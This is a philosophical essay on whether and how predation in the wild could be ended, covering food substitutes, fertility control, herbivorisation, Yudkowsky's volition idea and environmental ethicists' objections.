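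In the factory, a larva is fed without any deer suffering, which looks like the third row of the table. But outside the factory, the programme ends the conflict by ensuring there are no more wild larvae. As Galtung noted, a conflict can also end when one of the parties is gone. Whether this is bad for the fly depends on whether a fly has interests at all, and on whether never existing can harm a larva.

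To feed wild larvae instead, someone would have to influence where their mothers lay eggs. This is conceivable, because the females in the factories lay on material that workers prepare for them. In the wild, the material would have to attract a female more strongly than an open wound does. Researchers have also raised a few species of parasitoid wasp on artificial diets. But these wasps are often specialized, and a diet that suits one species may not suit another, so replacing living hosts for all of them would mean solving the problem thousands of times.

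### How much food it would take

Food for a few predators is fairly cheap. Redpath and colleagues estimated that feeding all the harriers at Langholm would cost about £11,000 a year for food. The labor was harder to sustain. According to Shooting UK, gamekeepers had to defrost the food each night and carry it to every nest the next day. This was practical with about three nests but cost too much when 14 harriers nested on the moor.

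Feeding every wild lion would take roughly 55,000 tonnes of meat a year. This assumes that each lion eats 5 kg a day and that there are about 30,000 of them, an old figure from Pearce that may now be too high. Six factories that each made 10,000 tonnes of cultured meat a year could supply this. By 2025, companies were selling cultured meat only in small quantities, in some restaurants and a few shops, and no company was making anything close to 10,000 tonnes a year. But people eat roughly 400 million tonnes of meat and fish each year, and an industry that replaced even a thousandth of that would make more than enough for every wild lion.

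Lions are among the easiest predators to feed, because they are large, few and easy to find. Nyffeler and Birkhofer (2017) estimated that spiders kill 400 to 800 million tonnes of prey each year. That is at least as much as all the meat and fish people eat, and about 7,000 to 15,000 times what the lions would need.

Delivering the food would be harder still. If a typical insect weighs a hundredth of a gram, even the lower estimate amounts to 40 million billion insects a year. Someone would have to replace each one with a portion of food in the right web or crevice and make the food move, because many spiders find prey by its vibrations.

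## What a food substitute leaves unsettled

If lions eat a food substitute, the gazelles they would have killed will die of other causes, and may have young first. The substitute therefore changes how many animals there are as well as how they die, and the extra animals need food too.

### A thousand deer without predators

Suppose 1,000 deer, half of them female, live in a valley and have 300 fawns a year. Their number is stable, so 300 deer also die each year. Predators kill 200 of them, and the other 100 die of disease, cold, hunger or accidents.

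Someone then feeds the predators so well that they stop hunting. In the first year 300 fawns are born and only 100 deer die, so the population grows by 20%, from 1,000 to 1,200. At that rate there would be 2,074 deer after four years and about 83 billion after a century, so producing more food for the deer could only postpone the problem.

If the valley can feed 2,000 deer, deaths will have to match births again once the herd reaches about that number. The last column of the table gives the average lifespan, which in a stable population is the number of animals divided by the number of deaths per year.

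| Situation | Deer | Births and deaths per year | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators hunt | 1,000 | 300 | 3.3 years |
| Predators don't hunt, births unlimited | 2,000 | 600 | 3.3 years |
| Predators don't hunt, births limited | 1,000 | 100 | 10 years |

In the second row, the average deer lives no longer than it did when predators were hunting. The valley holds twice as many deer, but most of them now die of hunger or disease, which may be slower and more painful than being killed by a predator. Hungry female deer tend to have fewer fawns, so the real result would probably be somewhat better than the one in the table. Still, the deer live much longer only if births fall.

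The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, calls this the counterproductivity objection. He thinks people have a strong moral reason to end predation if they can do so without causing greater harm. But he accepts that, given what ecologists know today, the objection is strong against almost any attempt to reduce predation.

One of McMahan's examples is Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior where inbreeding weakened the wolves. Their number fell from about 16 in 2011 to two in 2016. As the wolves declined, the moose increased from about 500 in 2011 to about 2,000 in 2019, growing about 19% a year, close to the rate for the imaginary deer. In 2018 and 2019, the US National Park Service brought in 19 new wolves. By 2023 there were fewer than 1,000 moose, partly because of the wolves and partly because food had run short. Writing before the Park Service decided to bring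 in wolves, McMahan allowed that more wolves might be better for the moose than mass starvation, but argued that controlling the moose's births would be better than either.

### What happens when people feed wild animals

The deer calculation assumes that food eventually limits the population. In 1990, the ecologist Stan Boutin reviewed 138 cases in which researchers had given extra food to wild land vertebrates, mostly small plant-eaters. Populations typically grew to two to three times their original size, but the extra food did not prevent crashes in populations that naturally rise and fall.

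In *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*, Krebs and colleagues (1995) describe an eight-year experiment in the Yukon. They gave some hares extra food, used electric fences to keep lynx and coyotes away from others, and did both for a third group. During the peak and decline of the hares' natural cycle, fencing doubled the number of hares and food tripled it. Together they increased it 11-fold, compared with the sixfold increase expected if the two effects were separate. A shortage of food therefore seems to have held back the hares without predators, as it would the deer.

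Not every population is short of food. *Food supplementation experiments revisited* compared three sites where snowshoe hares received food over two winters with three where they did not. The hares ate the added food and browsed less on wild plants, but the researchers detected no change in births, deaths or numbers. By contrast, Conservation Evidence's *Provide supplementary food to increase reproduction/survival* reports that red squirrels in a British Columbia experiment were more abundant after two years of feeding.

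These results also matter for the predators, since replacing their prey is itself a feeding experiment. If well-fed lions increased by 10% a year, their number and the 55,000 tonnes of meat they need would both double in just over seven years. Lions, like gazelles, would then need a limit on births.

### What fertility control has achieved

The most widely tested contraceptive for wild mammals is a vaccine called PZP. It makes a female produce antibodies that stick to her eggs and keep sperm from fertilizing them. A ranger can deliver it with a dart, but most versions need a booster every year or so. Manufacturers extract its protein from the ovaries of slaughtered pigs, so this method too would have victims until they found a substitute.

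On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, rangers have used the contraceptive PZP on wild horses since the 1990s. The herd reached about 175 and then shrank to around 100 over the next ten to fifteen years. Kirkpatrick and Turner (2007), in *Immunocontraception and increased longevity in equids*, found that mares treated for at least three years died at an average age of about 20, compared with about 6 for untreated mares. Part of this gap arises because a mare had to survive three years of treatment to be counted in the first group. But pregnancy and nursing are hard on a mare, so having fewer foals plausibly lengthened the treated mares' lives.

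Deer have been harder to manage. Rutberg, Naugle and colleagues (2004) recorded a 27% fall in the deer population over five years of contraceptive vaccination on the fenced campus of a government laboratory in Maryland. Pearce's essay for BLTC cites elephant contraception in South Africa's Kruger National Park as evidence that people can control a wild population without culling. In an early trial there, vaccinated females became pregnant about half as often as the others.

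These are small or enclosed populations of large animals that people can recognize and approach. To cut the valley's births from 300 to 100 with a vaccine that works 90% of the time, rangers would have to treat about three-quarters of the breeding does. For other animals the cut would have to be much larger. McMahan mentions that in some species only about 1% of the young survive to adulthood, so births would have to fall by about 99% for all the young to survive without the population growing.

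He expects scientists to develop a painless chemical method of regulating births that they can use selectively in the wild, and perhaps genetic changes that work without repeated treatment. This may well happen, but darting horses on an island is weak evidence that anyone could regulate births among mice or frogs.

### Whether a limit on young is a new conflict

A contraceptive could deprive a doe of something she wants, and we can measure any loss by counting her fawns. When predators hunt, 500 females have 300 fawns a year, or 0.6 each, and live 3.3 years on average, so the average female has two fawns in her lifetime. Under the limit, she has 0.2 a year for ten years, which is also two.

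This holds in any stable population with equal numbers of males and females, because the average female has to replace herself and one male. The limit therefore changes how fawns are distributed among females, not the average number per female. When predators hunt, many females die before they can breed and the survivors have several fawns. Under the limit, more females grow up, but each breeds less often.

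The vaccine may still leave a doe that would have survived anyway with fewer fawns. Every doe shares an interest in a limit that prevents starvation, but if a doe benefits from having fawns, she is best off when the limit applies only to the others. She is like the job applicant who has reason to support competition but would still rather win.

How serious this conflict is depends on what a doe wants. She seems to want to mate, and to protect and feed a fawn once she has one, but nothing suggests that she wants a particular number of fawns. PZP does not stop her from mating, though treated does may keep coming into heat for longer, with stags chasing them during that time. The same limit would be very serious for people, who often care a great deal about whether they have children and how many.

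The vaccine does not harm fawns that are never conceived, because they have no interests. Some philosophers still think that 2,000 good lives are better than 1,000, but that is a disagreement about what makes a world better, not a conflict between the interests of any deer.

### Turning predators into herbivores

Feeding predators also has to continue for as long as they exist. Bruers and colleagues therefore propose changing the predators instead, which they call *herbivorisation*. People would use genetic engineering or selective breeding to make each generation of a predatory species need and want less meat, until its members could live entirely on plants. Their teeth, jaws, guts and behaviour would change. No living animal's diet or character would be altered, because the changes would happen between parents and offspring.

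Evolution has produced similar results without human intervention. The giant panda belongs to the order Carnivora but lives on bamboo, and all plant-eating land vertebrates descend from predatory fish. People have also shifted diet in the other direction by breeding voles for predatory behaviour. These cases make herbivorisation conceivable, but the panda's ancestors changed over millions of years, and nobody has turned a lion into a healthy grazer.

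Bruers and colleagues compare their proposal with six others:

| Strategy | Their main objection |
|---|---|
| Leave predation alone | Prey go on suffering and dying |
| Kill predators painlessly | It deprives living predators of good lives and destroys their species |
| Sterilize predators | It also destroys the species, and would be hard to reverse |
| Separate predators from prey and feed them | It needs costly borders and restricts movement |
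| Let predators hunt robots that dispense cultured meat | The robots need constant maintenance |
| Reduce the pain and fear of prey | Animals need pain to avoid injury |

They would use the robots as a temporary measure while the predators changed. Herbivorisation is slow and would require experiments that harm some predators, but they argue that predation harms far more animals. They also expect the public to prefer herbivorisation to extinction, because people generally want species and their evolutionary lines to survive. They cite no survey to support this guess about public opinion.

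The former predators would compete with other animals for plants. Bruers and colleagues reply that they already do so indirectly, since a lion that eats a gazelle takes plant nutrients that the gazelle ate first. A rough calculation supports this reply. Only about a tenth of the energy an animal eats reaches its predator, so gazelles must eat about ten units of plant energy for each unit the lion gets. A lion that lived on grass and wasted half of what it ate would need only two, and the gazelles would lose some grass instead of being eaten.

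This saving lasts only if the gazelles don't multiply. Bruers and colleagues point out that adult elephants have few predators and generally don't overpopulate, and that animals eat less than a fifth of the plant matter on land. But Pearce, a co-author, used elephants in his earlier essay as an example of a population that people control with contraceptives. Elephants may not overpopulate where they can spread out or where droughts kill some of them, but a park's fences stop them from spreading out, and its managers may try to prevent drought deaths. Bruers and colleagues accept that fertility control may be necessary, and they ask for more research before anyone draws strong conclusions about ecosystems with only plants and plant-eaters.

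### McMahan on replacing a species

McMahan considers both turning predators into herbivores and letting predatory species die out, preferably through sterilization. He grants that a species may have value in itself, apart from its usefulness and the good of its members, but doubts that the loss of one species is always irreparable.

He argues that if nothing could make up for an extinction, the world would have become worse each time a species died out, even if several new ones appeared. It would have been better if all the earliest species had survived, even if humans had then never evolved. He finds this hard to believe. A person who dies is irreplaceable, but a new species might make up for an old one. If so, an equally majestic plant-eater could make up for the loss of the Siberian tiger.

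Tigers are a useful case because so few are left. Any effect their decline had on the forests has mostly happened already, so people could let them die out without much further disruption, or restore them and expose many more deer and boar to predators. McMahan thinks the suffering of the prey counts in favour of letting tigers die out, unless another predator would take their place.

His argument weakens the claim that every species must continue forever, but it does less to address the interests of individual tigers. A sterilized tigress can live out her life, but she will have no cubs, and a new species of grazer cannot compensate her for that. Herbivorisation at least lets her have young.

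### Whether the lion gets what it wants

A lion fed a substitute gets most of what it wanted, but it is less clear what an altered lion gets. Yudkowsky addressed the same question in *Three Worlds Collide*, a short novel he published online in 2009 to illustrate some points about the nature of morality.

In the story, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as central to being good. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves and find human pain as intolerable as humans find the eating of children. The Superhappies, by far the strongest of the three, propose that every species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious, and humans and Superhappies would come to want to do the same with their own. Humans would also stop feeling pain and embarrassment, and the Superhappies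 would take up human humour and art.

Everyone would be content if they all changed in this way. But the humans who receive the offer do not want to become beings who eat infants, even infants that feel nothing. In one ending, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut the route to human space, killing everyone nearby who cannot escape in time.

The settlement would serve the wants the parties have afterwards well, but it serves their current wants badly. Yudkowsky's 2004 definition of volition starts from the present mind, so altering people until they accept an outcome satisfies their volition only if they would have endorsed the alteration under better conditions. Without that condition, a system could satisfy anyone by making them want whatever was easiest to supply.

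Pearce's essay for BLTC describes a method open to this complaint. Researchers have steered rats by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and he suggests guiding predators away from violence in the same way. He argues that the animal would never feel forced. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the lion would get what it wanted. Francis wouldn't feel forced either if someone rewired him to be delighted that Charles ruled Milan.

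The methods differ in what happens to the present animal's want, and in whether the animal still gets what is good for it.

| Change | Present want | Is the animal's interest met? |
|---|---|---|
| A lion eats a substitute | Mostly satisfied | Yes |
| Electrodes steer a lion, and people feed it | Replaced | Largely, if the rewards do no harm |
| A lion's descendants are born herbivores | Left as it was | Yes, if the lion still has food |
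| A gazelle no longer minds being eaten | Removed | No, because it still dies |

Bruers and colleagues reject the last change partly because it would be perverse to alter people so that they no longer minded being slaves. The same objection does not apply to herbivorisation, because a healthy herbivore has no unmet need for meat, whereas the contented slave has still lost his freedom and the gazelle its life.

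Herbivorisation also does not remove any desire from living lions, so it neither satisfies their volition nor overrides it. The last lions that want to hunt eat substitutes for the rest of their lives, and later generations never want a gazelle. This would wrong the living lions only if they wanted their descendants to hunt. The Babyeaters have such desires about their children, as do many human parents who hope to pass on a religion or a language. As far as anyone can tell, a lioness wants only for her cubs to be fed and safe. Changing future generations is therefore more respectful to lions than it would be to people.

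### People who want lions to hunt

In a prize essay from 2023, the Oxford student Pablo Neira imagines a woman who finds an antelope trapped in branches while a hyena eats it alive. She could free the antelope, but the hyena might starve. In a second version, she can also give the hyena a plant-based food exactly like antelope meat. Neira thinks she should do both, and that people who still feel she should leave the animals alone may be relying on an intuition that no relevant consideration supports.

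They may instead be reluctant because they want the world to contain wild animals that live by hunting, without people managing them. Their reluctance cannot be for the hyena's sake, because the hyena gets its meal.

Holmes Rolston, an American philosopher who helped found environmental ethics, argued in *Disvalues in Nature* (1992) that the harm to prey is real but is part of a process that creates value. The prey's body sustains the predator, and over many generations predators and prey have made each other faster, more alert and more skilful. He thought a world with only plant-eaters would be poorer.

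One reply is that gazelles already have their speed, however they got it, and killing more of them does not create that value again. Rolston could answer that gazelles would slowly lose their speed if nothing chased them. Bruers and colleagues admit that they cannot predict how the defences of prey would evolve. They also argue that a forest does not value its own naturalness, while an animal values its welfare. They say we should save a baby from a burning museum before the *Mona Lisa*, since only the baby cares what happens to it.

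McMahan tests the value of ecosystems with another example. Someone moves all the sentient animals off an island to a place where they live equally well. Without them, the island's ecosystem collapses, and nobody will ever visit the island again. A government could restore the ecosystem or spare thousands of patients some brief but intense pain during surgery. McMahan thinks the government should help the patients. This suggests that a healthy ecosystem matters less than suffering when the two compete. Rolston could accept that, because he admired the lives of the animals that hunt and flee, and in the example those lives continue elsewhere.

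Others oppose intervention out of respect for the animals. The philosopher Tom Regan wrote that people should let wild animals be, because predators and prey are generally competent to live their own lives. McMahan answers that a prey species may be good at surviving while most of its members are not. He compares non-intervention to standing aside, in the name of self-determination, while one group in a country massacres another. Unlike that group, a lion has no choice about killing, but the comparison shows that letting wild animals be can mean leaving a gazelle to be killed.

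None of these replies proves that Rolston's want rests on a mistake. He knew that predation hurts. A person could know every fact in this dispute, care about gazelles, and still prefer a world with wild lions.

### Wants that a growing supply does not satisfy

While nobody could end predation, Pearce and Rolston could disagree about it without getting in each other's way, which in Aubert's terms was dissensus. Once people can change predators, a solution for the lion and the gazelle also puts the two sides in competition, because the same savannah cannot both keep its wild predators and lose them.

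The commenter on Arbital's page who asked what a fair dictator should do accepts that growing resources could make such conflicts unimportant, as far as people only want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and the commenter thinks these are almost bound to conflict, because satisfying any of them takes resources.

Suppose Nora wants as much of the world's wild land as possible to be free of predation, and Hal wants as much of it as possible to keep predators that hunt. Each also wants a comfortable home.

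| Outcome | Nora's share | Hal's share | Homes for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor society, land divided equally | 50% | 50% | No |
| Rich society, land divided equally | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Rich society, Nora decides | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Rich society, Hal decides | 0% | 100% | Yes |

Getting richer settles their claims to a home but not their claims to the land, where the shares always add up to 100%. A second planet would not help either, because Nora would want that one free of predation too.

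The commenter's "almost" is still too strong, since two people may both want malaria gone, and more money helps them both. Hal's wish may also be more flexible than it sounds. If he wants to see lions use their strength and skill, the robot prey might satisfy him, and Nora would have no objection. If he would be content with wild hunters on a tenth of the land, Nora could have the rest. But if he values a wild hunt that no one has arranged, with a real animal as prey, any substitute removes what he wants.

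Arbital suggests that a small minority who care strongly about animals could protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich. That is reasonable for farms, where most people only want the meat, but less so for wild predation, where people like Hal may care as strongly as people like Nora. Their extrapolated volitions would then lack coherence, and a system that acts only on coherent wishes would leave the lions hunting, as Hal wants, even though he had persuaded no one.

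### Whether the conflicts keep getting smaller

Someone who still wants to go ahead can point out that the losses are shrinking. At first, a gazelle lost its life. If predators are fed and births are limited, a doe has fewer fawns than she might have had. If predators are changed into herbivores, Hal loses a landscape he loves. It would be odd to let animals go on dying in agony because the remedy will start an argument among people who are otherwise well off.

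This is a strong reason to prefer the later conflicts to the earlier ones, but it does not show that conflicts will run out. If each solution left a conflict at most half as serious as the last, ten solutions would leave one less than a thousandth as serious as the original. But losses can shrink at every step without approaching zero, as in the sequence 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on, which never falls below 0.5. The number of losers also matters, since a remedy that saves 20 gazelles but mildly upsets a billion people may not reduce the total loss.

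No supply of food can keep up with steady population growth, so the sequence could end in agreement only if someone limited births among both the prey and the fed predators without depriving them of much they want. The substitutes would also have to last, and no animal could suffer or die to provide them. And once people had learned and reflected as much as they could, none of them could still want something that another wanted to end.

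The last condition is the hardest to meet. Hal might meet it if his reasons for hunting turned out to allow a substitute, or if he came to think that his love of wild hunting did not justify the harm to the gazelles. He might also reflect for a lifetime and love hunting more. A system could make him stop, as the Superhappies would, but he would then have lost the dispute without agreeing to anything.
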